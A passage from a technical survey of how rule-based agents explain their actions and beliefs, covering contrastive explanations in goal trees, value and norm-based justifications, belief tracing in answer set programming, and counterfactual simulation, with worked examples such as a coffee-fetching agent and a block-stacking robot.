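| Factor | Where the program finds it | "…instead of a colleague's card?" | "…instead of going to the shop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee. | A goal above the action | dropped | kept |
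| I had my own card. | The action's precondition, and the condition on that option | kept | kept |
| A staff card was available. | The condition on getKitchenCoffee | dropped | kept |
| Ann was not in her office. | A failed condition at getCoffee | dropped | kept |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's. | The choice at getStaffCard | kept | kept |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | The choice at getCoffee | dropped | kept |

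When the foil is the colleague's card, the two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that card. If the program had dropped every common ancestor, it would have dropped the preference too. The explanation would then have been only that the agent had its own card, which does not explain why it didn't use the colleague's.

When the shop is the foil, all six factors remain, including two unrelated to the shop. One is Ann's absence, which explains why the agent did not go to her office, and the other is the preference between cards, which mattered only after the agent had chosen the kitchen. The filter removes factors above the relevant choice, but it keeps factors about every rejected option at that choice and everything below it that led to X.

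*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) sets a stricter test for reasons drawn from behaviour trees, a related kind of tree that controls robots. Each reason must have a contrary condition that would have led to the foil. Ann's being in would not have led the agent to go to the shop, so her absence would fail the test. The paper also requires the fact and the foil to concern the same variables and to exclude each other, whereas Winikoff looks at their positions in the tree.

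### Foils that nobody states

People often leave the foil out and just ask "Why did you get your own card?". Winikoff's program then considers every valid foil and includes any factor that appears in the answer for at least one of them. If vf(X) is the set of valid foils for X, and E(X/f) is the set of factors that explain X rather than f, the answer is:

```
E(X/?)  =  the union of E(X/f) over every f in vf(X)
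```

Ideally, a valid foil F would be any action the agent did not do but could have done instead of X. Checking this directly would require the program to explore other possible runs, so Winikoff tests the shape of the tree instead. The closest common ancestor of X and F must be a "choose one" node, and each action must be a possible first step in its own branch below that node.

By this test, the valid foils for getOwnCard are getOthersCard, goto(office) and goto(shop). Going to the office counts even though Ann was out, because the test ignores conditions. This is sensible, since the questioner may not know she was out. But goto(shop) alone brings in all six factors, so the answer to a question that names no foil is as long as the full explanation.

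The definition gives a stranger result for "Why did you go to the kitchen?". Going to the kitchen is the second step of its branch, so it has no valid foils and the union is empty. This makes some sense because the agent was continuing its plan, not making a new choice. But the listener probably wants to know why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop, which it decided one step earlier. A program could move the question back to the start of the branch or give the full explanation instead.

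Guessing a single foil is also risky. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains that it has a spatula. The foil behind this answer is tossing the pancake in the air. Somebody who wondered why the robot did not wait longer would want to hear that the first side was ready, which the filter had removed. (Participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full explanation in this scenario.)

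### How much shorter the answers are

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, up to five levels deep and with up to five children per node, roughly matching a pancake-making agent from earlier research. For each action, the program created a run that included it, then counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. The median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full explanation had more than about ten factors.

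Part of this reduction comes from how the random trees were built. Winikoff's published code gives each action its own precondition but no effects, so no action establishes a condition for another. Each earlier action therefore adds a factor to the full explanation, which the contrastive explanation leaves out. In the coffee tree, by contrast, going to the shop puts the agent at the shop, so a full explanation of buying coffee there can omit that condition. The reduction may be smaller in domains where most actions prepare for later ones, although Winikoff also found substantial reductions on two example trees from a programming competition, one for controlling an elevator and one for logistics.

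The test also leaves out actions without a valid foil, such as going to the kitchen, and it counts factors without checking whether they are the ones a listener needs.

### Whether a stored preference is a reason

The explanation "I preferred my own card" may only repeat that the agent chose its own card, rather than explain why. Under the 2026 definition, the program finds an option that was available but not taken, and reports that the agent preferred the one it took. It does not look up a preference, so an agent that chose at random would give the same explanation.

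This is a practical concern because programmers sometimes set an agent's priorities simply by the order of the plans in a file, as *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) points out. Winikoff's tree can represent this as a fixed-order choice, for which the program cites the failed conditions of earlier options rather than valuings. But if the programmer marks the choice as free, the explanation will include a preference that the agent never had. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found that people are particularly likely to prefer explanations with valuings, which makes a spurious valuing harder to notice.

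An explanation that cites a preference, even a real one, also needs to give the reason for it. In the six-factor answer, the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. But in *Why Bad Coffee?*, coffee quality is the overriding preference, so an agent with money should have gone to the shop. Stating the preference for kitchen coffee does not explain what outweighed quality.

Winikoff and colleagues address this by attaching values to the options. Each way of getting coffee has a quality, a cost and a distance from where the agent starts:

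| Option | Quality | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | bad | none | from the start to the kitchen |
| Office | good | none | from the start to Ann's office |
| Shop | very good | high | from the start to the shop |

The program compares these values and describes the difference. An agent that chose the shop can say that it values quality most and that the shop has the best coffee. One that chose the kitchen can say that it accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. From these answers, the listener can learn what would have to change for the agent to choose differently.

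The wording can still be one-sided. In another example, quality and price are equally important, distance matters less, and the agent starts near the shop. The program explains that the shop is better on quality and distance than the other two options. It does not mention that the shop is the only option that costs money, although price matters as much as quality.

"Cheaper and closer" also leaves open why those advantages outweighed quality on this occasion. Cranefield and colleagues offer a way to calculate this, in a model of a care robot that chooses meals for an elderly person. Each value v, such as health or wealth, has a target level T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time unless the robot's choices raise it. The importance of the value when the robot is pursuing goal g is:

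```
CI(v)  =  sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))
```

Here sal(v, g) is how relevant the value is to the goal, and f turns the shortfall into a degree of importance. Suppose the coffee agent has a target of 100 for both enjoyment and wealth, both are equally relevant, and f leaves the shortfall unchanged. If enjoyment is at 80 and wealth is at 40, their importance is 20 and 60, so saving money is three times as important. If wealth rose to 95 after payday, its importance would fall to 5, and the same agent could reasonably go to the shop.

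Citing these figures would explain why the agent preferred the kitchen today and might not tomorrow, but somebody still had to choose the figures. In the meal example, pizza adds 20 points to the user's desire and toast takes 10 from their health, and the robot can give no further reason for either number. Value annotations therefore answer the objection that "I preferred it" is an empty explanation, as long as the agent actually used them to choose, but they do not show that its priorities are good.

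### Agents that follow explicit norms

A programmer can also state separately what an agent ought to do, as a set of norms. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, describe norms as flexible constraints that an agent can violate, unlike executability conditions.

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built an agent that explains itself by its norms. Their example is a robot in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its user wants both, but the robot has only enough money for one. It has two rules, written in a temporal logic (a logic for statements about what holds over time):

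```
priority 1:  ⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
priority 0:  ⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))
```

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The upper rule forbids leaving with anything unpaid for, and the lower one tells the robot to leave with everything. The ⟨o⟩ tells the planner to count violations separately for each object. The robot may trade off rules of equal priority according to their weights, but no amount of compliance with a lower-priority rule can justify breaking a higher one. Counting the violations for some possible courses of action gives:

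| Course of action | Objects stolen (priority 1) | Objects left behind (priority 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Take both, pay for the watch | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Buying either object is optimal, and the robot bought the glasses. The user can now ask why any statement φ was true of its conduct, provided the logic can express it. The program answers as follows:

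1. If φ was not true, the robot corrects the question. Asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. If φ is true of every possible course of action, the robot says that the alternative was impossible. It could not have bought everything.
3. Otherwise, the program constructs a course of action in which φ is false, and compares its violations with those of the actual one.

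When the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but that doing so would have broken more important rules. If the user asks how, it describes taking both objects and paying only for the watch. Steps 2 and 3 distinguish what the robot could not do from what its rules prohibited, a distinction the search through executability conditions could not make.

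The comparison also gives an answer when two options tie. When the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. The user can then learn that it would have bought the watch instead. In the previous section, the corresponding search over axioms returned nothing when two places to put a block were equally good.

The stock phrase "more important rules" can mislead, though. Suppose the user asks why the robot bought something. The best alternative without buying anything is to leave empty-handed, which is worse because two objects stay behind instead of one. The robot would then have broken the same minor rule twice instead of once, but the template would have it say that this "would have broken more important rules". A listener would naturally think of the rule against stealing. Asking the robot which rules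 it meant would clear this up.

The program has no reply to an alternative better than what the robot did, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot always acts optimally in a world without chance. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz later covered the underlying algorithm in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (2020). In a poster for that paper, they say the planner is impractical for nontrivial domains. They also hope to drop the assumption that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do.

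A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), lets the user change the rules as well as ask about them. If the user tells the robot to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything, the robot replies that it would have just left the store. The user can thus test whether a rule changed what the robot did, which Krarup and colleagues' method does not allow. But when a user adds a rule against leaving the store, the robot lists its earlier departure as a violation. That rule did not exist when the robot left, so an accurate account of its reasons would have to use the rules in force at the time.

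The ranking of the rules raises the same question as a stored preference. When asked why stealing the glasses would have been worse, the robot says that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. This answer restates the two priority numbers in English but gives no reason for them. Unlike a valuing that a program infers from the choice itself, though, the ranking helped produce the decision, because the planner used those numbers to choose the robot's actions.

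## Why the agent believes something

Most of the explanations so far cite beliefs, such as that the orange block was below the blue one, that the ball has an irregular surface, or that Ann was not in her office. A listener who doubts one of these will ask why the agent believes it. The answer set lists what the agent believes but not which axiom produced each literal, so the agent must work that out when asked.

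### Tracing a belief to its sources

Mota and Sridharan call their method belief tracing. It relies on the two parts of an axiom, the head (its conclusion, to the left of the arrow) and the body (its conditions, to the right). The program builds a proof tree with the questioned belief at its root:

1. Find every axiom whose head matches the belief.
2. Fill in the objects in each axiom's body, and keep the axiom only if the answer set supports the whole body.
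3. Add a branch to the tree for each axiom kept, with the literals that support it.
4. Treat each of those literals as a new belief to explain, and repeat until no branch has a further supporting axiom.

Branches end at observations and at facts that the programmer supplied, because these have no conditions to trace.

In their example, somebody asks the robot why it believes that object ob1 is unstable. Two axioms matter, shown here in simpler notation:

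```
¬stable(ob1)     ←  small_base(ob1)
small_base(ob1)  ←  below(ob2, ob1), size(ob2, small), size(ob1, big)
```

The first axiom has the belief as its head, and the answer set contains small_base(ob1), so the program keeps it. It then looks for an axiom that concludes small_base(ob1), and finds the second one. The answer set contains all three of its conditions, and no axiom leads to any of them, so the tree is complete:

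```
¬stable(ob1)
└─ small_base(ob1)
     ├─ below(ob2, ob1)
     ├─ size(ob2, small)
     └─ size(ob1, big)
```

The robot replies that ob2 is below ob1, ob2 is small and ob1 is big. This answer gives the leaves of the tree and skips the small base, which is the step that connects size with stability. Most listeners can fill that in. (How much of a proof to tell is a separate choice, which depends on the listener.)

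Some beliefs come from the agent's own actions. At step 2 the robot believes that the blue block is on the table. This belief follows from a causal law that putting a block on a surface causes it to be on that surface. The trace therefore ends at putdown(blue, table) at step 1, and the robot can answer that it put the block there. Dodampegama and Sridharan's pseudocode would find this causal law because it accepts any axiom with the right head. However, they describe the axioms their agent searches for as state constraints, and a search limited to those would leave the belief unexplained.

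### When several axioms support the belief

When two or more axioms support the same belief, each gives a correct derivation. Dodampegama and Sridharan's agent selects one, but they give no rule for the choice. One of the shortest derivations is a sensible default, since each extra axiom is another step for the listener to follow and another possible error in the agent's knowledge.

Erdem (2023), in *Explanation Generation in Applications of Answer Set Programming*, describes a way to find a shortest explanation. It belongs to BioQuery-ASP, a program that answers questions about genes, drugs and diseases. The program gives each rule and each literal a weight, which is the number of rule applications needed to establish it:

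```
W(rule)     =  1 + the sum of W over the literals in its body
W(literal)  =  the smallest W among the rules that support it
```

Suppose the program contains the facts c and d, and the rules "a if b and c", "a if d" and "b if c". Each fact has weight 1, so b has weight 2. The first rule for a has weight 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the second has weight 1 + 1 = 2. BioQuery-ASP chooses the rule with the lower weight, so it explains a by citing d.

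The shortest explanation is not always the most informative. In another of Erdem's examples, a user asks which drugs treat asthma or react with epinephrine, and one answer is doxepin, which does both. The explanation through asthma takes three rules. The one through epinephrine takes four, only because the database lists epinephrine first in the reacting pair and the program needs an extra rule to reverse the order. A user who sees only the shortest explanation is therefore told about asthma, and not about the reaction with epinephrine, because of how the database orders two names. BioQuery-ASP can reduce this problem by generating more explanations, each using as many rules as possible that the earlier ones did not use.

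### Circular support

The block robot infers "above" from "below". Suppose a programmer adds the reverse rule, so that the robot can also infer "below" from "above":

```
above(A, B)  ←  below(B, A)
below(B, A)  ←  above(A, B)
```

Suppose a robot has two rules, both true. The first is that X is above Y if Y is below X, and the second is that Y is below X if X is above Y. The camera reports that the orange block is below the blue one, and somebody asks why the robot believes that the blue block is above the orange one. The program uses the first rule to trace this belief back to below(orange, blue). The robot observed this, but the program keeps tracing because below(orange, blue) is also the head of the second rule, whose condition is in the answer set. That condition is above(blue, orange), the belief the trace started from, so the trace repeats. Mota and Sridharan's steps don't check for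 this, so the branch never ends.

A program can stop tracing and still give a circular explanation. Dodampegama and Sridharan's pseudocode collects the literals to be traced in a set, so a program that handled each member once would stop here. But it could still answer that the blue block is above the orange one because the orange block is below the blue one, and that it believes the orange block is below because the blue block is above. These two statements would support each other even if the robot had never seen the blocks.

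In that case, though, the robot would believe neither of them. The test for answer sets derives everything that follows from the facts, and without an observation neither rule can apply first. So every belief in an answer set has some derivation that does not depend on itself, and the tracing program only has to find one.

One way to do so is to number the rounds of the derivation. Facts and observations belong to round 0. Any other literal belongs to the first round in which a rule produces it from literals of earlier rounds. In the unstable-object example, the three leaves are in round 0, the small base in round 1 and the instability in round 2. The program may then use a rule in an explanation only if all the beliefs in its body come from earlier rounds than its head.

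For the two blocks, below(orange, blue) is in round 0 and above(blue, orange) is in round 1. The program accepts the first rule but rejects the second, which would use a literal from round 1 to support one from round 0, so it stops at the observation. Every branch must end because the round numbers fall at each step and cannot go below zero. Logicians call such a justification well-founded.

*Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib, 2008) builds the same restriction into graphs called off-line justifications. Each arrow runs from a literal to something its truth value depends on. The arrow has a plus sign if the literal depends on that thing being present and a minus sign if it depends on that thing being absent. No path made only of plus arrows may lead from a true literal back to itself.

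Circular explanations are acceptable when they explain why the agent does *not* believe something. Suppose the robot has no information about where a green block is relative to the pig. If somebody asks why it does not believe that the green block is above the pig, it can answer that it would first have to believe that the pig is below the green block, and that it could believe this only if it already believed that the green block is above the pig. The robot holds neither belief because nothing outside the circle supports either one.

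### Absent beliefs

The household robot from the first section believes that a book b1 is in the study. The rule behind this belief has two conditions, that b1 is a book and that the robot does not believe it is a cookbook. The second condition cannot be traced further because no axiom has "not cookbook(b1)" as its head, so the four steps cannot explain why the robot does not believe that b1 is a cookbook.

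To explain the absence, the program has to look at the rules that could have produced the belief and show that every one of them failed. Suppose there are two:

```
cookbook(B)  ←  title_mentions(B, cooking)
cookbook(B)  ←  contains(B, recipes), not novel(B)
```

Suppose also that b1 is a novel that contains recipes, and that its title does not mention cooking. The title explains why the first rule failed, but this would not convince someone who had noticed the recipes. A complete answer also includes the fact that b1 is a novel, which blocks the second rule. The agent can explain a belief it holds by giving one successful rule, but to explain why it lacks a belief, it must give one failed condition from every rule that might have led to it.

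Explaining why the robot lacks one belief can require explaining why it holds another, and vice versa. The second rule failed because the robot believes that b1 is a novel, so the program can trace that belief in the ordinary way, perhaps to a catalogue entry. If that belief had depended on the robot not believing something else, the program would have to go through all the rules that could have supported the missing belief.

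The agent would need a separate rule or observation, such as a librarian's statement, to support the stronger belief ¬cookbook(b1), which means that b1 is definitely not a cookbook. The program could trace this belief in the usual way.

### Defaults, broken defaults and inertia

The belief that b1 is in the study also rests on a default. If the robot answers "Because b1 is a book", the listener may think that all books are kept there. A more accurate answer is "Books are usually in the study, and I have no reason to think this one is an exception", because the listener then learns what kind of information would change the robot's mind.

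A default can have many exceptions, and listing every one that did not occur quickly becomes silly. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) gives the example of a shooting in which Suzy pulls the trigger, the gunpowder explodes, and the bullet hits and kills Billy. Wet gunpowder or a bulletproof vest, for example, might have prevented his death. A program can represent these as exceptions, but it sounds odd to say that Billy died because the gunpowder was not wet. The paper cites research suggesting that people think of causes as departures from what is normal, which would justify leaving out exceptions that did not occur.

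It is harder to explain a belief that a default has failed. Suppose the robot's default is now that books start out in the library, with a consistency-restoring rule (marked with a plus sign) to fall back on if the default leads to a contradiction. The number is the time step:

```
loc(B, library, 0)   ←   book(B), not ¬loc(B, library, 0)
¬loc(B, library, 0)  ←+  book(B)
```

At step 3 the robot reaches the library and sees that book b2 is not there. It doesn't know of anyone moving b2, so if b2 had been in the library at the start, it would still be there. To remove the contradiction, the solver uses the second rule to assume that b2 was not in the library at step 0.

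A tracing program that treated this like any other rule would find only one condition, book(b2), and the robot would explain that b2 was not in the library because it is a book. That condition determines which objects the assumption can apply to, but the robot makes the assumption to resolve the contradiction. A program can find the contradiction by removing the assumption, trying to solve the problem again, and reporting what now conflicts. Debugging tools already do something similar. For example, Fandinno and Schulz describe DWASP, which uses a solver to identify the rules that make a program inconsistent. The robot could then answer, "I did not find b2 in the library at step 3, and I know of nobody who moved it, so I assume that it was not there to begin with." A listener who moved the book can then correct the robot.

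Inertia supports beliefs about things that have stayed the same. At step 3, after picking up the orange block, the robot still believes that the blue block is on the table. This follows from the inertia axiom, because the robot believed it at step 2 and has no reason to think it has changed. The belief at step 2 follows from the causal law and the robot's action of putting the block there at step 1. A good answer is "I put it there at step 1, and as far as I know nothing has moved it since". If the robot had waited a hundred steps, the tree would contain a hundred nearly identical links, but the answer should be the same.

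If the program has to explain every absence, inertia also produces a huge number of equivalent explanations. Fandinno and Schulz consider a light that comes on when somebody presses switches a and b together and goes off when somebody presses c and d together. Suppose it came on at step 1 and nobody has touched the switches since. To explain why it is still on, the program must give a reason why it did not go off at each later step. Either "nobody pressed c" or "nobody pressed d" is enough. That makes two choices per step, so after ten steps there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications, all of which amount to saying that nobody turned the light off.

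### Methods for justifying an answer set

An answer set solver proposes candidate sets and checks them, so if we asked it why it had returned one, it could say only that the set passed the test. Researchers have developed several methods for giving a better answer, and they disagree mainly about how to treat absences. Fandinno and Schulz compare the best-known ones:

- Off-line justifications show every step of a derivation, and explain false literals as well as true ones.
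- LABAS justifications treat derivations as arguments that can attack each other. They show the facts and absences that a conclusion rests on but leave out intermediate steps, much as the robot left out the small base.
- Causal graphs show which facts and rules produced a belief, in order, and take absences for granted. An extended version adds whatever prevented or permitted the result.
- Why-not provenance lists the changes to the program that would make a literal true or false. A justification that requires no change explains how things actually are.

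Their example about James Bond shows the differences. Dr. No has put a drug in Bond's drink, which will paralyse him unless he has had an antidote that day. The secret service gives him the antidote every day except on holidays:

```
rule 1:  paralysed  ←  drug, not antidote
rule 2:  antidote   ←  not holiday
fact:    drug
```

On an ordinary day Bond is fine. If we add the fact "holiday", he is paralysed. The methods explain the two outcomes as follows (the last row applies the definition of why-not provenance to the example):

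| Method | Why is Bond not paralysed? | Why is he paralysed on a holiday? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-line and LABAS | He had the antidote. | He had the drug and no antidote, because it was a holiday. |
| Causal graph | No explanation | He had the drug. |
| Extended causal graph | Rule 2 prevented the drug from paralysing him. | The holiday allowed the drug to paralyse him. |
| Why-not provenance | Rule 2 is in the program, and neither "holiday" nor "paralysed" is a fact. | Rule 1, the drug and the holiday are in the program, and "antidote" is not a fact. |

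The basic causal graph worked well for the shooting, where the explanation didn't need to mention that the gunpowder was dry. Here it leaves out something most people would want to know, which is that Bond did not get the antidote. Both beliefs depend on an absence, of moisture in the gunpowder or of the antidote, but gunpowder is normally dry, whereas Bond normally gets the antidote. The form of the rules does not show this difference, so a program needs information about what is normal to mention the second absence and omit the first.

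The methods also differ when the solver has simply made a choice. In an earlier example, the robot could put the blue block on the table or on a green block, and neither was better. A minimal program for this has two rules: the block goes on the table if it does not go on the green block, and it goes on the green block if it does not go on the table. The program has two answer sets, one for each place. If the solver returns the one where the block is on the table, a LABAS justification is circular: the block is on the table because it is not on the green one, and it is not on the green one because it is on the table. An off-line justification stops at "it is not on the green one" and marks that as an assumption. Pontelli and colleagues introduced this mark for literals that the solver guessed and that have no meaningful explanation. The off-line justification is better here because it shows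 that the robot had no reason to prefer the table. The mark cannot replace harder explanations, because the definition allows it only for literals that the rules leave open.

### Systems that keep the derivation

s(CASP), a reasoner for answer set programs, starts from a query and works backwards through the rules, as Prolog does, so there is no need to reconstruct a derivation afterwards. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, explain that the justification of an answer is the trace of the successful derivation. If the query fails, s(CASP) justifies the negative answer with a trace of the negated query. It can also turn these traces into English.

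A household example comes from Tudor, Arias and Gupta (2025), in *VECSR*, who use s(CASP) to plan tasks in a simulated home. One rule states that an object is movable if it is grabbable and the program cannot show that it is *not* movable. The program knows that a bowl is grabbable. In outline, the proof that the bowl is movable looks like this:

```
movable(bowl)
├─ grabbable(bowl)        a fact
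└─ not ¬movable(bowl)     no rule or fact shows that the bowl cannot be moved
```

The absence has its own branch, which the four tracing steps would not have explored. The method is slow, however. With nearly 3,000 lines of facts about the simulated home, the simplest tasks took more than three minutes and the more complicated ones took days, until Tudor and colleagues removed facts that each task was unlikely to need.

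Another system, xclingo, works with the widely used solver clingo. The programmer attaches sentences to rules, and xclingo builds a tree from the sentences of the rules that applied. Rules without a sentence do not appear, so the programmer can hide a long chain of inertia by leaving the inertia axiom without one. The tree follows positive support, as the basic causal graph does, and does not explain absences. The sentences read more naturally than a list of literals, but nothing ensures that a sentence means the same as its rule.

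Storing reasons alongside beliefs predates answer set programming. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which works alongside a problem solver and records the justifications for its beliefs. Each justification lists the beliefs that must be present and those that must be absent. For "the book is in the study", "it is a book" must be present and "it is a cookbook" must be absent. If the problem solver later concluded that the book was a cookbook, the system would withdraw the belief about the study and anything that depended on it. To do this correctly, it also had to ensure that no belief supported itself in a circle. An agent could use the same records to answer "why?", and they are closer than a reconstructed proof to the stored reasons that Langley and colleagues wanted an agent to have.

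### A justified belief can be false

Truth maintenance systems, despite their name, track what an agent has reason to believe, which may not be true. The same applies to every method in this section. Suppose ob2 is large but the camera detects it as small. The robot will conclude that ob1 is unstable and trace this to ob2's size. The explanation is an accurate account of how the robot reached its conclusion, but the conclusion is wrong because the stack is stable.

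A belief can also be true when its explanation is wrong about the world. Suppose ob2 is large and has an irregular surface that the camera missed. The stack is unstable, as the robot believes, but the surface is the cause. Someone who trusted the explanation might replace ob2 with a bigger object that is just as uneven. Watching the stack fall would confirm the robot's belief without revealing the mistake.

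What the explanation does give the listener is a list of things to check. It is more useful if it says where each one came from. BioQuery-ASP reports, for example, that epinephrine targets the gene ADRB1 according to CTD, one of its databases, so a biologist can look up the entry. A robot could similarly distinguish what it saw from what it was told or assumed. (If a neural network supplied the belief, the trace ends at the network's output.)

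A belief that something is absent is harder to check because there is no entry to look up, and the agent may not have searched everything it knows. To make s(CASP) faster, Tudor and colleagues give it only the facts about the relevant room, so for brushing teeth it receives facts about the bathroom. If the toothbrush is in the bedroom and somebody asks the agent why it believes there is no toothbrush, it could correctly answer that its program contains no facts about one, even though the full description of the home does. To avoid misleading the listener, the agent would have to add that it considered only the bathroom.

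## What would happen, or would have happened

An agent cannot use belief tracing to say what would happen if a ball rolled into the stack of blocks, because the answer set contains only what the agent already believes.

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for several kinds of question. Sridharan applies it to the question about the ball and also, in discussing his results, to "why not" questions. Dodampegama and Sridharan apply it to "What will be the action of the human in step I?", which supposes nothing contrary to fact. The questions need different procedures:

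| Question | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| What will somebody else do? | What will the person pick up next? | Predict an action from a model of that person. |
| What would follow from an event now? | What would happen if somebody rolled the ball? | Add the event to the current state and apply the rules. |
| What would have followed from a different past? | What if you had not picked up the blue block? | Change a past step, and decide how much of the rest to keep. |
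| Why X instead of F? | Why did you put the blue block on the table instead of on the ball? | Give a reason for something it really did. |

The fourth question asks for a reason rather than an outcome, and the searches through axioms, plans and goals described earlier can answer it. Only the third question is counterfactual in the strict sense, because it starts from something that did not happen.

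### Simulating an event

Mental simulation uses the same rules as planning. A planner searches for actions that lead to a goal, whereas in a simulation the questioner supplies the action and the program works out where it leads:

1. Start from the most recent state that the agent knows.
2. Check that no executability condition forbids the event, then add it.
3. Apply the causal laws to find its direct effects, and the state constraints to find what follows from those.
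4. Let every fluent that nothing has changed keep its value.
5. If the question is about a later step, repeat with the actions that come next.

Sridharan's robot answered that the structure of blocks would be unstable, but he does not list the rules behind this answer. If the orange block is in the ball's path, two rules like these would be enough:

```
causal law:        roll(ball) causes hit(ball, A)  if in_path(A, ball)
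state constraint:  ¬stable(B)  if hit(ball, A), above(B, A)
```

The simulation then gives:

| Literal | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| below(orange, blue) | true | true | Nothing changed it. |
| above(blue, orange) | true | true | It follows from "below". |
| hit(ball, orange) | false | true | The causal law |
| stable(blue) | true | false | The state constraint |

From the causal law alone, the robot can infer only the collision. To infer that the stack would be unstable, it also needs the state constraint and its belief that the blue block is above the orange one. If the listener asks why the stack would be unstable, the robot can trace the belief through the simulated state as it would through a real one. It could not add that the blue block would fall, because neither rule covers falling.

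The check in step 2 prevents some bad answers. Suppose somebody asks at step 0 what would happen if the robot picked up the orange block. The rule about covered blocks forbids this, so the program has no answer set, and the robot should reply that it cannot pick up the block. *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) shows what can go wrong if a program drops such conditions. The program could put block A on block B, then put block C on B as well, and then move C to the table. Because moving a block away clears the one underneath, the program would conclude both that nothing is on B and that A is still on B.

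### Predicting what somebody else will do

In the simulated kitchen, a person acts at the same time as the agent. To say what the kitchen will look like in five steps, the agent therefore has to predict what she will do. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2026), in *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly*, give this procedure for a question about a future step:

1. Start from the latest observation.
2. Predict the person's next action, and compute the agent's own.
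3. Simulate both actions to get the next state, and repeat until the step in question.
4. Predict the person's action at that step, and note the conditions that led to the prediction.
5. If the question supposes a different action at that step, substitute it and simulate one more step.

The predictions come from fast-and-frugal trees, which are small decision trees that can give an answer after any question. Each tree says yes or no to one action, and a further decision tree chooses an action from their outputs. The inputs include the person's last two actions, her position, what she is holding, the current task, and whether she expects guests. The initial trees needed only 1,000 examples of past behaviour. An invented tree for picking up a water glass might look like this:

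```
Did she just find the glass?          no  → will not pick it up
Are her hands free?                   no  → will not pick it up
Does the current task need a glass?   no  → will not pick it up
                                      yes → will pick it up
```

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the "yes" branches are active, and the agent can cite them as its reasons for the prediction. In Dodampegama and Sridharan's example, the agent instead replied that it predicted the person wanted to bring the glass to the table. The inputs Dodampegama and Sridharan list do not include what the person wants, so a literal account of the prediction would name the conditions in the tree.

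The questioner then asked what would happen if the person picked up the cutlets at step 2. The agent replied that they would be in her hands at step 3. This is correct but not very informative, because it restates the causal law for picking things up. The agent had planned to pick up the cutlets itself at step 5, so a more useful answer would have been that it would need a new plan. The procedure cannot give this answer because it stops one step after the hypothetical action. As printed, the procedure also collects the reasons for the prediction that the question replaced, although the agent rightly left them out of its reply.

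The trees predicted the person's actions with 85% accuracy. If each prediction independently had an 85% chance of being right, the chance of getting five in a row right would be 0.85⁵, or about 44%, though real errors are unlikely to be independent. A wrong prediction can put the simulation in a state that the person never reaches, which makes the next prediction worse. But if the agent predicts two actions in the wrong order, the simulated kitchen may still be right once both are finished. A logic program chose the simulated person's actions, so the 85% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the trees would predict a real person's.

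### Changing something in the past

Now suppose that the robot has finished its plan and is holding the orange block. Somebody asks what would have happened if it had not picked up the blue block at step 0. The answer depends on what the robot assumes about the steps that followed:

| What stays the same | What follows | Does the robot get the orange block? |
|---|---|---|
| Both later actions, without exception | It would have to put down a block it is not holding. | No such history is possible. |
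| The later actions, except those that become impossible | Both drop out, because the orange block is still covered. | No |
| The goal, with a new plan allowed | It picks up the blue block at step 1 and the orange one at step 3. | Yes, one step late |
| The goal and the original three steps | It runs out of time. | No |

The second row follows a method from Liu and Belle's *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025). After removing some actions from the start of a history, their program goes through the rest in order and keeps each action that is still possible, without looking for a new plan.

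"I would not have got the orange block" and "I would have got it anyway" can therefore both be correct, but neither is a good answer by itself. The robot could say that the rest of its plan would have failed, but that it would have made another plan and picked up the orange block one step later. (If the questioner meant that the robot could never pick up the blue block, a new plan would not help unless somebody else moved it.)

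The same choice arises for other people's actions. Dodampegama and Sridharan's agent can simulate from a recorded step, but they do not specify whether the person then repeats her recorded actions or the simulation predicts them again. Suppose she fetched the water glass, and somebody asks what would have happened if the agent had fetched it first. If the simulation replays her actions, she goes to the bedroom for a glass that is no longer there, but if it predicts them again, she may do something useful instead.

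Judea Pearl's theory of causation includes a general method for questions about a different past. It uses structural models, in which some background variables get their values from outside, and each of the other variables has an equation that determines its value. The method has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background conditions.
2. Action: replace the equation for the thing we want to change with the value we want to give it.
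3. Prediction: work out the result from the remaining equations and the inferred background.

A simple forward simulation lacks abduction. Suppose the robot puts a green block on an object whose surface it could not see, the block falls off, and somebody asks whether the blue block would have fallen too. If the robot's rules allow a block to fall only from an irregular surface, it can infer that the surface was irregular (abduction), replace the green block with the blue one (action), and conclude that the blue block would also have fallen (prediction). Before trying the green block, the robot could not have predicted whether the blue one would fall.

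The consistency-restoring rules described earlier allow a similar inference. When the robot did not find a book in the library, it assumed that the book had not been there to begin with. It could therefore say that setting out earlier would not have helped.

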